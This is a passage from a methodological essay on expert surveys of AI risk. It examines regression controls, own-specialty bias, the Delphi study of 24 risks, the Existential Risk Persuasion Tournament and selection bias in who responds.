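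Researchers can also build the intermediate step into the model. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 computer science master's students. They used a structural equation model, a set of regressions in which the outcome of one can be an explanatory variable in another. In their model, cultural values such as individualism affect how much benefit people expect from AI, which in turn affects whether they support its use. They found that expected benefit influenced support for using AI but not for regulating it.

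The model's arrows are assumptions that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues made beforehand. They assumed, for example, that people's existing support for AI does not lead them to expect benefits from it. They also compared students with the general public rather than comparing disciplines. But the same approach would suit a survey that records both field and beliefs about AGI.

Controlling for employer is problematic for a similar reason. Partly because of their training, economists who study AI may be more likely to work at universities, and machine learning specialists at companies. Holding employer fixed shows only whether economists and computer scientists at the same kind of institution disagree. That comparison is useful, but it may understate the overall difference between the two fields.

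Controlling for some variables can create a gap between fields that don't differ. Suppose half of all computer scientists and half of all philosophers are worried about catastrophe. Among computer scientists, 30 per cent of the worried and 10 per cent of the unworried take jobs in AI safety, since the work is close to what they already do. Among philosophers, 10 per cent of the worried and none of the unworried take such jobs. Then 75 per cent of the computer scientists in safety jobs are worried, compared with all of the philosophers. A researcher who compared only people in safety jobs would find a gap of 25 points between two fields that are equally worried. Adding a term for safety work to a regression can produce a similar false gap.

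### Bao's comparison of scientists who publish on AI

One study, Bao's (2022) University of Wisconsin–Madison doctoral dissertation *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, puts several disciplines into the same regression. It uses the survey of 2,352 AI scientists that O'Donovan and colleagues cite. Bao searched a large database of academic papers for work on AI from 2010 to 2020, and emailed 29,655 corresponding authors at US institutions in March and April 2022. The analysis excluded people in the arts and humanities and those who said their work had nothing to do with AI, leaving 2,199 respondents.

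Respondents could tick several research fields, and Bao sorted them into four groups: 1,111 in computer and information science, 506 in the physical sciences (including engineering and mathematics), 382 in the life sciences and 261 in the social sciences. Sixty-three people are in both the physical and the life sciences. Anyone who ticked computer science went into that group, whatever else they ticked, which probably makes the groups look a little more alike than the disciplines are.

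Respondents rated how likely AI was to bring about various harms and benefits, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). The risk index is the average rating for four harms and has a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The benefit index covers the economy, national security, health and the fight against terrorism, and has a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0.

The regression for each index included field, age, gender, political views, attitudes to scientific authority, attention to news, the number of areas in which the respondent had worked with other researchers, and the other index. The table shows how much the two indices changed with some of these traits, with everything else in the model held fixed. The figures for age come from the standardised coefficients and the standard deviation of age, 13.1 years.

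| Difference between two respondents | Risk index | Benefit index |
|---|---|---|
| Life scientist instead of computer scientist | −0.16 | −0.14 |
| Physical scientist instead of computer scientist | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Social scientist instead of computer scientist | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| Twenty years older | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Man instead of anyone else | +0.07 | +0.20 |
| One step more conservative on social issues (5-point scale) | −0.12 | +0.10 |
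| One step more attention to political news (5-point scale) | +0.19 | −0.03 |

The adjusted field effects are small. The largest, for life scientists on the risk index, is 0.15 standard deviations, about the same as the effect of a twenty-year difference in age and less than that of a one-step difference in attention to political news. Its p-value is 0.011, just above the 0.01 threshold that Bao set, though Bao still reports it as a finding. For social scientists, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to +0.16 standard deviations. A survey of this size would have detected a large difference between them and the computer scientists if one had remained after the adjustments.

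Field and collaboration together explained an additional 0.7 percentage points of the variation in the risk index. Political views and attitudes to science added 4.6 points, attention to news added 3.5, and the whole model explains only about 10 per cent. Bao entered the professional traits last, so any variation that field shares with politics or news reading counted toward those earlier variables.

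The age coefficient gives an idea of how much seniority could distort other surveys. A fifteen-year age difference corresponds to about 0.1 standard deviations on the risk index, roughly the typical gap between LEAP's groups, so an average age difference of fifteen years between two groups could by itself produce or conceal a gap of that size. Age could explain much less of the 1.4-standard-deviation gap that Severin Field found between safety researchers and academics. Even if the safety researchers were twenty years younger, age would account for only about a tenth of it, and that estimate relies on a coefficient from a different survey and a different question. The economists in the invented example above, whose ratings fell by 0.02 points a year, were more than twice as sensitive to seniority as Bao's respondents were to age.

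Bao's model includes only some of the terms in the general equation. It uses age to represent seniority, although Bao also recorded the length of respondents' academic careers. It has no term for employer, although Bao knew that 63 per cent of respondents were university faculty and 17 per cent were scientists or engineers in industry. Country of work does not vary, because every respondent worked at a US institution. Country of origin can still vary, and the answers of the Chinese and European graduates in the 2019 survey suggest that it can matter for some hazards. A US sample also does not show whether the fields are equally close in Europe or Asia.

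Several of the controls may also be mediators. Working as a social scientist could make someone follow political news more closely or change their politics, and either could make them more worried about AI. Suppose, for illustration, that social scientists are half a step more liberal than computer scientists on both economic and social issues, and pay half a step more attention to political news. Bao's coefficients for these are 0.07, 0.12 and 0.19 points per step, so together they would add 0.19 points to the social scientists' risk index. Adding the direct effect of 0.04 would bring the gap to 0.23 points (about 0.2 standard deviations), nearly six times the adjusted figure. Bao's regression tables don't report the gap without these controls, so the true figure could be smaller or larger. Some of it would not be an effect of field, since many people hold their political views before they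 choose a subject.

The risk index measures how likely people think the harms are overall, so two fields can have the same index but rank the harms in opposite orders. In the whole sample, the harm rated most likely of the four was AI giving some people too much power (5.2), followed by the displacement of workers (5.0), threats to personal liberties (4.6) and worse inequality (4.5). If social scientists rated inequality a point higher than computer scientists did and job displacement a point lower, their index would be the same, but inequality would move from last place to first or second. Testing for this would require a separate regression for each harm. The ranking would still cover only harms to society at large, because the index leaves out cyberattacks, false information and loss of control.

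Life scientists rated both the harms and the benefits as less likely than computer scientists did. This suggests that they expected AI to change less, so it doesn't look like a difference in ranking either. Bao also sorted the respondents into five groups by their pattern of answers. The largest, with 41 per cent, thought both harms and benefits likely, and the smallest, with 6 per cent, leaned towards indifference. Life scientists' odds of being in the indifferent group rather than the largest one were 2.4 times those of computer scientists who matched them on the other traits. If the odds for a computer scientist were one to seven, as in the whole sample, those for a similar life scientist would be about one to three. The survey took place in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, and biologists who had little reason to expect much from AI then may well expect more now.

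A 2016 study by Bertoldo and colleagues, cited by Bao, found more disagreement about the risks of an older technology, nanotechnology. Scientists from different specialties largely agreed about its benefits but not about its risks. Physicists and chemists thought the benefits clearly outweighed the risks, while toxicologists, life scientists and social scientists thought the two were about equal. Toxicologists study the damage that substances do to living things, whereas many of the life scientists in Bao's survey probably use AI as a tool for their own research, so the two groups may have had quite different reasons to think about harm.

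## Whether specialists rate the hazards of their own specialty highest

AI experts may worry most about the hazards they study, like the toxicologists who worried about nanotechnology. Security researchers may be most worried about cyberattacks, for example, and labour economists about jobs. If so, a survey's ranking of hazards depends partly on how many specialists in each hazard took part.

The own-specialty effect is the extra weight experts give to a hazard because they study it. Averaging ratings over several hazards mostly hides this effect. For example, if a specialist in inequality rated that harm one point higher for this reason, their score on Bao's four-harm risk index would rise by only a quarter of a point.

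### The formula

An equation separates the effect from two other reasons for a high rating:

rating = expert's general level + hazard's average + s × own + error

An expert's general level is how far their ratings tend to be above or below other people's across hazards. The hazard's average is the rating it would get from an expert with an ordinary general level who doesn't specialize in it. "Own" is 1 if the hazard belongs to the expert's specialty and 0 otherwise, so *s* is the own-specialty effect in points on the rating scale. The error covers everything else.

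In an invented example, two experts rate two hazards from 1 to 5.

| | Cyberattacks | Job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Security researcher | 5 | 4 |
| Labour economist | 3 | 4 |

The security researcher rates cyberattacks two points higher than the economist does, but only one of those points is an own-specialty effect. Each expert rates their own hazard one point above the other hazard, so if the effect is the same size for both, the two hazards have the same average and *s* is 1:

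s = ½ × [(5 − 4) + (4 − 3)] = 1

Without the extra point each expert gives the hazard in their own field, the security researcher would rate both hazards 4 and the economist would rate both 3. The other point of the gap on cyberattacks therefore comes from the security researcher's higher ratings overall. The two experts agree on job losses only because the economist's extra point offsets this difference.

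If each expert had rated only their own hazard, the data would consist of a 5 and a 4. Those ratings would be consistent with any value of *s*, because cyberattacks might be the worse hazard or security researchers might be more pessimistic. To measure *s*, a survey needs experts to rate hazards both inside and outside their specialties, and each hazard needs ratings from insiders and outsiders.

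Severin Field's comparison of safety researchers with academics can't show whether specialists rate the hazards of their own specialty highest. Nearly all of its statements were about advanced AI and work on its safety, so it is unclear whether the safety researchers would also have been more worried than the academics about disinformation or fraud.

Specialists can rate their own hazard higher than their colleagues do without ranking it first. If environmental harm has an average rating of 2.5, loss of control has an average of 4 and the specialty effect *s* is 0.5, an environmental specialist whose ratings are otherwise average will rate environmental harm at 3 and loss of control at 4.

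For probabilities, the equation works better with logarithms, because experts' estimates of rare events often differ tenfold or more. The own-specialty effect then becomes a multiplier. A multiplier of 2 means that specialists give a hazard twice the probability they would if it were outside their specialty.

### Why specialists might worry more, or less

Specialists may know of dangers that others have never heard of. A biologist who has read about laboratory accidents can imagine more ways for a pandemic to start than an economist can. The same reading could also lead the biologist to overestimate the danger, and specialists have some interest in believing that their subject is important. If specialists rate the hazards of their own field higher than others do, either explanation would fit, so the ratings alone can't show whether the specialists are well informed or biased.

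Familiarity can also reassure people who work with a hazard every day, because they know the safeguards and the practical obstacles and have seen many alarms prove false. On this account, *s* would be negative and outsiders would overestimate the danger.

People who claim to know the same hazard can react to it in opposite ways. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, one panellist wrote that toxic content from AI had already led to deaths and could do children lasting harm. Another complained that colleagues were overlooking the role of users, saying that most toxic content comes from people who prod the AI to produce it. Only panellists who had claimed knowledge of toxic content rated that risk, so both were presumably insiders. An own-specialty effect is an average over such people, so it could be close to zero even if many specialists react strongly in one direction or the other.

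### The Delphi study of 24 risks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland ran the study in three rounds. The panellists gave their first ratings, with optional reasons, in September 2025 and could revise their ratings in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Panellists rated the severity of each risk they knew about twice, once assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the ten areas of harm the ratings covered, including physical injury, financial loss, democratic norms and privacy.

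The table shows the seven risks that ranked in the top five for severity or for top concerns. The severity figures assume no new mitigations.

| Risk | Experts claiming it | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Top-concern share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 (31%) | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 80 (29%) | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 96 (35%) | Outside top five | – | 22.1% |
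| Dangerous capabilities | 120 (44%) | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 112 (41%) | Outside top five | – | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 (25%) | 3.49 | 16.6% | Outside top five |
| False information | 71 (26%) | 3.44 | 12.8% | Outside top five |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or self-replication, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own behaviour. "Weapons and cyberattacks" means people deliberately using AI to do harm. Saeri and colleagues admit that these two categories overlap. "Loss of consensus reality" is the fear that personalised falsehoods will leave people without a shared set of facts.

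The five mean severities lie within 0.05 points of each other, so their order means little. More strikingly, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

These are the figures that an own-specialty effect could distort, because every severity rating came from somebody who claimed to know the risk. In terms of the equation, the published mean for each risk is

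mean severity = claimants' average general level + hazard's average + s

If the specialty effect *s* is the same for every risk, it raises all 24 means equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. With an *s* of 0.3, the mean of 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks would be 3.19 without the effect, and the estimated chances of catastrophe would probably be lower too. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be particularly concerned about risks within their own areas.

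The ranking changes if *s* or the general level differs between groups of claimants, and the groups vary a lot in size. Lack of transparency had 163 claimants and environmental harm only 34. Environmental harm was one of the five risks rated as having a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, at 12 per cent. It may belong among those five, or its 34 claimants may be unusually worried about all the risks. Other panellists, who might have rated it lower, were not asked to rate it.

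Panellists could also claim expertise easily. They made 2,296 claims, an average of about 8.4 each, or more than a third of the risks listed. Someone who claims expertise in eight risks is a specialist only in a loose sense, so these data would understate any effect of real specialisation.

Overreliance ranked eighth by concern but only twentieth by severity. Only the 111 people who claimed to know about it rated its severity, so the gap could arise because people who know the risk find it less alarming than others do. Saeri and colleagues similarly suggest that risks outside one's expertise may be more salient. They also suggest that the severity scale doesn't capture everything that concerns people, which seems at least as likely for overreliance. The category includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, which are hard to express in deaths, dollars or damaged institutions.

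### How little the totals reveal

The concern question does meet the requirement that insiders and outsiders judge the same hazards, because the whole panel could answer it. What the published totals lack is a split between the two groups. For weapons and cyberattacks, let *x* be the share of claimants who chose the risk and *y* the share of everyone else who did. About 31 per cent of the panel claimed it and 26.8 per cent chose it, so

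26.8 = 0.309 × x + 0.691 × y

One equation with two unknowns has many solutions.

| Claimants who chose it (x) | Others who chose it (y) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | Familiarity reassures completely |
| 27% | 27% | No difference |
| 50% | 16% | Claimants choose it three times as often |
| 87% | 0% | Only claimants worry about it |

At most 87 per cent of specialists (26.8 ÷ 30.9) chose the risk, and the share would be that high only if no outsider chose it. It could be as low as zero, because there are enough outsiders to account for every choice. The headline numbers would be the same in either case.

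Even the limits of 0 and 87 per cent assume that claimants were as likely as the other experts to answer the question about their top concern. Saeri and colleagues write that all 272 experts answered it, but the reported 21.6 per cent is not a possible share of 272 people, since 58 of them would be 21.3 per cent and 59 would be 21.7. All the top-concern shares in the table match whole numbers of people if 213 answered, so about 59 experts probably skipped the question or dropped out before it. If all 84 claimants answered, the upper limit would be 68 per cent (57 choices among 84 people), and if fewer than 58 did, it would be 100.

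The range is narrower for risks that many people claimed as a specialty and few chose as a top concern. At most about 49 per cent of those claiming dangerous capabilities can have put it in their top three. The share could also be zero, as it could for every risk in the table with a top-concern share.

The five risks in which the most panel members claimed expertise were lack of transparency, governance failure, loss of human agency, lack of capability or robustness, and AI pursuing its own goals. None of them is among the panel's five leading concerns. On average, 36 per cent of the panel claimed expertise in each leading concern, compared with 35 per cent for the average risk. The concern ranking therefore doesn't simply reflect how many experts knew each risk, although there could still be a sizeable own-specialty effect hidden by large differences in how worrying the risks are.

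### A test that the public data would allow

Saeri and colleagues have put their data online. If the files show each expert's claims next to the same expert's top concerns, anyone can estimate the effect. Experts choose at most three risks however gloomy they are, so the general level largely drops out, and the remaining task is to separate a risk's overall popularity from the pull of expertise. A standard choice model does this by giving every risk a weight for each expert:

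weight = risk's popularity × k if the expert claims it, or × 1 if not

The chance that the expert picks a risk first is that risk's weight divided by the sum of all 24 weights. If *k* is 1, expertise makes no difference. If *k* is above 1, experts are more likely to pick risks they know, and if it is below 1, they are less likely to.

Suppose all 24 risks are equally popular and an expert claims eight as within their own areas. If *k* is 1, the expert's first choice is one of those eight 33 per cent of the time (8 out of 24). If *k* is 2, the eight have a total weight of 16, the same as the other sixteen, and the figure is 50 per cent. If *k* is one half, it is 20 per cent.

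Pooling all the risks would show fairly precisely whether specialists rate their own hazards highest, but a single risk would not. For weapons and cyberattacks, the respondents probably included about 66 experts who claimed the risk as a specialty and 147 who did not, and a comparison of groups that size reliably detects only gaps of about 18 percentage points or more. Pooling 213 experts' answers on 24 risks gives 5,112 expert-risk pairs. If every expert used all three choices, an average of 12.5 per cent would name any given risk as a top concern, and the pooled comparison would reliably detect a gap of about three points between claimed and unclaimed risks.

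Nobody appears to have published this comparison. MIT's *Delphi findings* describes the project's interactive charts, which sort the answers by risk, severity level and scenario. None of the charts separates the people who claimed a risk as their specialty from those who didn't.

People may tick the boxes of the risks that already worry them, which would push *k* above 1 even if expertise had no effect. Overlapping categories could lower *k*. For example, an expert on AI-designed pathogens might claim expertise in weapons and cyberattacks but choose dangerous capabilities, and the model would count that as a choice outside the specialty. Analyzing experts who claimed only three or four risks separately would be a useful check, since they are closest to specialists in the ordinary sense.

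### Specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also allows a comparison, because nearly all its participants gave probabilities for several hazards. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed the questions and wrote up their arguments in teams, and the organisers offered incentives for accuracy and for persuading others. To avoid spreading dangerous information, the organisers kept the questions on pathogen catastrophes out of the team discussions and asked them in separate surveys before and after.

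The table gives median forecasts for a catastrophe by 2100, again defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Specialists in that hazard | Specialists ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.9 |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. At first sight, this suggests that specialists overrate the hazards of their own specialty or that superforecasters underrate them.

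Experts in other hazards are a better comparison group here than superforecasters, who differ from specialists in much more than subject. The Forecasting Research Institute gives figures for this comparison on nuclear weapons.

| Nuclear risk | Superforecasters | Nuclear specialists | Experts in other hazards | General existential-risk experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasters | 88 | 13 | 45 | 15 |
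| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.5% | 1% | 1.4% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1.83% | 3.4% | 4% | 3.08% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 8% | 8% | 7.24% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.19% | 0.7% |

Nuclear specialists were no more worried about a nuclear catastrophe than experts on other risks, and their median estimates for 2030 and 2050 were slightly lower. The twofold gap between experts and superforecasters therefore reflects something that experts share across specialties.

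For extinction, by contrast, the specialists' median estimate was nearly three times that of experts in other hazards, though the general existential-risk experts gave an even higher one. The specialists may be more pessimistic about nuclear winter, the collapse in temperatures and harvests that might follow a large nuclear exchange. Participants disagreed a great deal about nuclear winter, which matters more for extinction than for the chance of war. But with 13 specialists, the sample could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could miss moderate differences in either direction.

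The nuclear comparison also doesn't account for how high each person's risk estimates are in general. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks, so this general level varies a lot between people. If nuclear specialists give lower estimates than other experts for every other hazard, their equal estimates for nuclear catastrophe would suggest that they rate their own hazard higher than their general level would predict. Checking this would require the nuclear specialists' own forecasts for AI and pathogens, but "domain expert" in the tournament's tables means a different set of people for each hazard, so those forecasts are mixed in with everyone else's.

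Experts outside the nuclear field, many of them AI specialists, gave a nuclear catastrophe twice the probability that superforecasters did. If AI specialists were also twice as pessimistic as superforecasters about AI for general reasons, they would have put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 4.3 per cent. They put it at 12 per cent, which is 2.8 times as high. As a rough estimate of how much higher AI specialists rate the risk because it is in their own field, 2.8 is probably too high, because experts in other fields may also have been more worried about AI in particular than the superforecasters were. A factor near 3 is a reasonable upper guess, and a factor near 1, which would mean no specialty effect, can't be excluded.

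It's also not clear how specialised the AI specialists were. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though McCluskey dealt with only a small share of the tournament's participants. If that impression was right, the 12 per cent comes mostly from people who study the dangers of AI rather than build it, and would be closer to the views of the safety researchers in Severin Field's survey than to those of the authors AI Impacts polled.

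The specialists' extra worry seems to come mainly from what they expect artificial general intelligence to do, rather than from expecting faster technical progress. In the same account, specialists and superforecasters gave much the same forecasts for AI's scores on three benchmarks in 2030. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI rose only from 0.38 to 1 per cent, still below the AI specialists' 3 per cent.

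### Biology specialists and their pathways

The biological forecasts come from even fewer people, with fourteen biology specialists answering the first survey and seven the last. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, cautions that they don't represent the field, partly because the organisers recruited people who study extinction. Their answers are still useful because they went in different directions within a single specialty.

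| Forecast | Superforecasters | Biology specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity in five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen does the same | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Biological weapon attacks with over 1,000 deaths, by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Laboratory escapes with over 1,000 deaths, by 2050 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Biological weapon attacks with over 100,000 deaths, by 2050 | About 0.2 | 0 |

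The last three rows are expected numbers of events, so an escape that a panel of experts considers 30 per cent likely to have caused an outbreak counts as 0.3 of an event. The specialists put the chance of extinction a hundred times higher than the superforecasters did, but they expected slightly fewer laboratory accidents and no very large attack by a state or terrorist group.

Williams offers two explanations for the mismatch. People may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster, or the specialists may have had in mind routes that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. Whether a survey finds an own-specialty effect may therefore depend on whether it asks about a broad disaster or a specific chain of events. Knowing the details may reassure specialists about each chain while they remain worried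 about the subject as a whole.

In the tournament, every type of expert's estimates made biological risk the least likely of the three man-made dangers to cause a catastrophe. The specialists' estimates came from biologists for pathogens, AI specialists for AI and nuclear specialists for nuclear weapons, so they don't show that biologists themselves ranked biological risk last.

*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, has the same limitation. In it, 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated how much large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might raise the risk of epidemics. The sample included no experts from other fields, so the study can't show whether biologists were more or less worried than, say, nuclear experts would have been. When asked to assume safeguards, such as mandatory screening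 of orders for synthetic DNA, the specialists lowered their estimates almost to the level without such models, so people who know the available remedies can evidently be reassured by them.

### Whether the specialists' extra worry was justified

Checking forecasts against outcomes could show whether specialists see risks that others miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. These were short-term questions on topics such as AI benchmarks, nuclear and biological weapons, and renewable energy.

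Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both were much more accurate than educated members of the public, and both underestimated the progress of AI, so the specialists were not alarmist about the technology's speed.

This evidence has little bearing on forecasts for 2100, because a person can predict benchmark scores well and have no idea whether a much more capable system would kill anybody. But it does weaken the claim that specialists' higher estimates deserve more trust simply because they specialize in the subject.

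### Physicists, engineers and life scientists on nuclear waste

The clearest evidence that experts closest to a hazard can worry less about it comes from an older technology, nuclear energy. For *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), Barke and Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 US scientists and engineers about environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Physicists, chemists and engineers, whose training is closest to how reactors and waste stores work, saw less risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than life scientists did.

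Whether specialists rate the hazard of nuclear waste higher or lower than other scientists do depends on who counts as a specialist. Physicists and engineers study the source of the danger, while life scientists study the damage radiation does to living tissue. Specialists rate the hazard lower if only the physicists and engineers count, as expected if familiarity reassures, and higher if only the life scientists do. Toxicologists and physicists differed over nanotechnology in much the same way.

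Part of the gap in nuclear waste ratings probably exists because life scientists perceived more environmental risk than physicists overall. They also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not agreed to them, and wanted stricter environmental management. If, for example, they had rated every other environmental hazard 0.4 points higher than physicists did and nuclear waste 0.6 points higher, only 0.2 points of the gap would be specific to nuclear waste.

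Barke and Jenkins-Smith also found that, independently of field, scientists at universities or in state and local government tended to see greater nuclear risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private laboratories. A physicist's low concern about nuclear waste could therefore be due to their field or their employer.

Machine learning engineers understand how AI hazards arise, while scholars of the media, labour or public health understand the damage they cause. The Delphi study's list of 24 risks does not separate these two kinds of expertise. Someone who builds tools for finding software flaws and someone who studies attacks on hospitals would both claim expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. If the first rated the risk low and the second rated it high, *k* could come out near 1. The study did record the type of organisation each panellist works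 for, so an analyst could at least compare those claiming expertise at companies with those claiming it at universities. But only nine of the panellists who gave their employer worked at a company developing the most advanced AI, too few for separate estimates.

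## Who is invited and who answers

Even if all the Delphi panellists had rated all 24 risks, their answers would have shown only the views of the people who joined the panel. Selection distorts survey results when the people who enter a specialty, are invited to a survey or answer it differ from those who do not. It can make experts in two fields appear to disagree when they hold similar views, or hide a real disagreement.

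People who already worry about a hazard may choose to study it, as some safety researchers may have done. Even if every specialist answered a survey, their replies couldn't show whether the work had made them worry.

A survey team distorts its comparison of fields when it recruits experts in each field from a different kind of source. If it recruits economists at a workshop on AI risk and computer scientists from the author list of a large technical conference, the economists will probably be more worried about AI than economists in general. Invitees' opinions may also affect whether they reply.

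### A gap between two fields that agree

Suppose a team invites 1,000 people from each of two fields, and 20 per cent of each field are worried about AI. In field A, worried people reply more often than the rest.

| | Invited | Reply rate | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field A, worried | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Field A, not worried | 800 | 7% | 56 |
| Field B, worried | 200 | 8% | 16 |
| Field B, not worried | 800 | 8% | 64 |

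In field A, 30 of the 86 people who reply are worried, or 35 per cent. In field B, 16 of 80 are, or 20 per cent. The 15-point gap would just pass a significance test at the 5 per cent level, even though the two fields are equally worried overall. The overall response rates, 8.6 and 8 per cent, are too similar to reveal the problem.

The size of the distortion depends on the ratio of the two reply rates:

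odds of worry among respondents = odds in the field × (reply rate of the worried ÷ reply rate of the others)

The odds are the number of worried people for each unworried one. In field A they are 0.25 × 15 ÷ 7 = 0.54, which means 35 per cent are worried.

Controlling for seniority and region would not remove this gap. If worried members of field A reply twice as often as unworried ones, whatever their seniority or region, the respondents in each seniority and regional group will be more worried than the group as a whole.

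The same mechanism can hide a real difference. In a hypothetical field C, 35 per cent are worried, but 7 per cent of them reply, compared with 15 per cent of the others, perhaps because the worried distrust the organisers. About 20 per cent of its respondents would be worried, the same as in field B.

### How the survey teams found their respondents

| Survey | Source of invitations | Invited | Replied | Rate |
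|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Conferences, a national association, most-cited authors | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at six AI venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| McClain and colleagues | Authors and speakers at 21 conferences | 8,377 | 1,013 | 12% |
| Field | Mostly NeurIPS authors | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| Bao | Corresponding authors at US institutions | 29,655 | 2,352 | 8% |
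| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of papers posted online | 99,516 | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Saeri and colleagues, tracked channels | Expert database, nominations by participants | 826 | 163 | 20% |

Survey teams calculate response rates differently. The 7.6 per cent reported by O'Donovan and colleagues includes everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3 per cent finished it, and the 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3 per cent of those invited. For the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues count people who answered at least one question and leave out 1,607 email addresses that failed. About 14 per cent of the people they reached finished, so their completion rate was between two and three times as high. They paid respondents 50 dollars for a survey that took about 16 minutes, whereas O'Donovan's team at University College London paid nothing. In a pilot for the AI Impacts survey, paid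 invitees had replied much more often than unpaid ones.

The Delphi study's 20 per cent response rate covers only part of its panel. Saeri and colleagues also recruited through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Those two routes apparently supplied about 109 of the 272 experts, and nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it. Saeri and colleagues warn that self-nominated experts may be more concerned about AI than others. Participants could also nominate colleagues, a method called snowball sampling, which tends to recruit people who already share views.

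The entry rules narrowed the panel further by requiring applicants to have at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions on AI governance and risk. University posts counted only if they focused on those subjects. A computer vision professor who had never written about risk would probably not have qualified. If the panel's computer scientists and lawyers gave similar answers, this could be because the rules admitted only people who already took AI risk seriously.

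Field's survey recruited safety researchers and academics mostly by different routes. The invitations went mostly to NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of the Cambridge programme that supplied most of the safety researchers. The fellows heard from someone in their own programme, whereas the NeurIPS authors heard from a stranger. This difference could explain part of the large gap between safety researchers and academics, but the published data can't separate the effect of recruitment from that of group.

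*Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, spread its invitations roughly evenly across research areas, but some areas supplied far fewer of the 53 respondents than others. Some respondents may have received the link from a colleague rather than from the organisers. The survey was anonymous, so the organisers couldn't check whether people favoured their own areas. They asked everyone to answer in their own area of expertise, hoping that any bias would be about equally strong across areas.

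O'Donovan and colleagues offered their questionnaire only in English, to authors who had published in English, which can exclude researchers who work in other languages. This probably matters little within machine learning, where most researchers publish in English. It would matter more in a comparison with law, since many legal scholars write about their own country's law in that country's language.

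### Comparing people who replied with people who didn't

Surveys can't record the views of people who don't reply, but researchers can compare their traits with those of respondents. For the first AI Impacts survey, which had a 21 per cent response rate in 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compared 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents. The comparison ruled out a large bias from the measured demographic traits, but not from anything unmeasured. Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying degree of bias in the 2019 survey, though respondents had lower citation scores than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities.

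Grace and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 with 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of people working in industry was 61 per cent as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66 per cent as large. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84 per cent as likely.

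These imbalances hardly affect the overall risk estimates. Researchers in industry and universities gave the same median probability of extinction. Among people with at least 1,000 citations, 59 per cent put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents. People who had graduated in Asia gave a median probability of extinction of 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among those who had graduated in Europe and North America, so a more balanced sample would, if anything, have produced slightly higher estimates.

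None of these comparisons covers opinion, the trait that matters in the example of fields A and B. Worried and unworried people can have the same age, employer and number of citations.

### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

The most common objection is that people who reply may hold different opinions from those who don't. A commenter called lilly raised it in January 2024 under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post on the results. The commenter argued that, with only 15 per cent replying, the many AI researchers who don't worry about AI's risks may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently.

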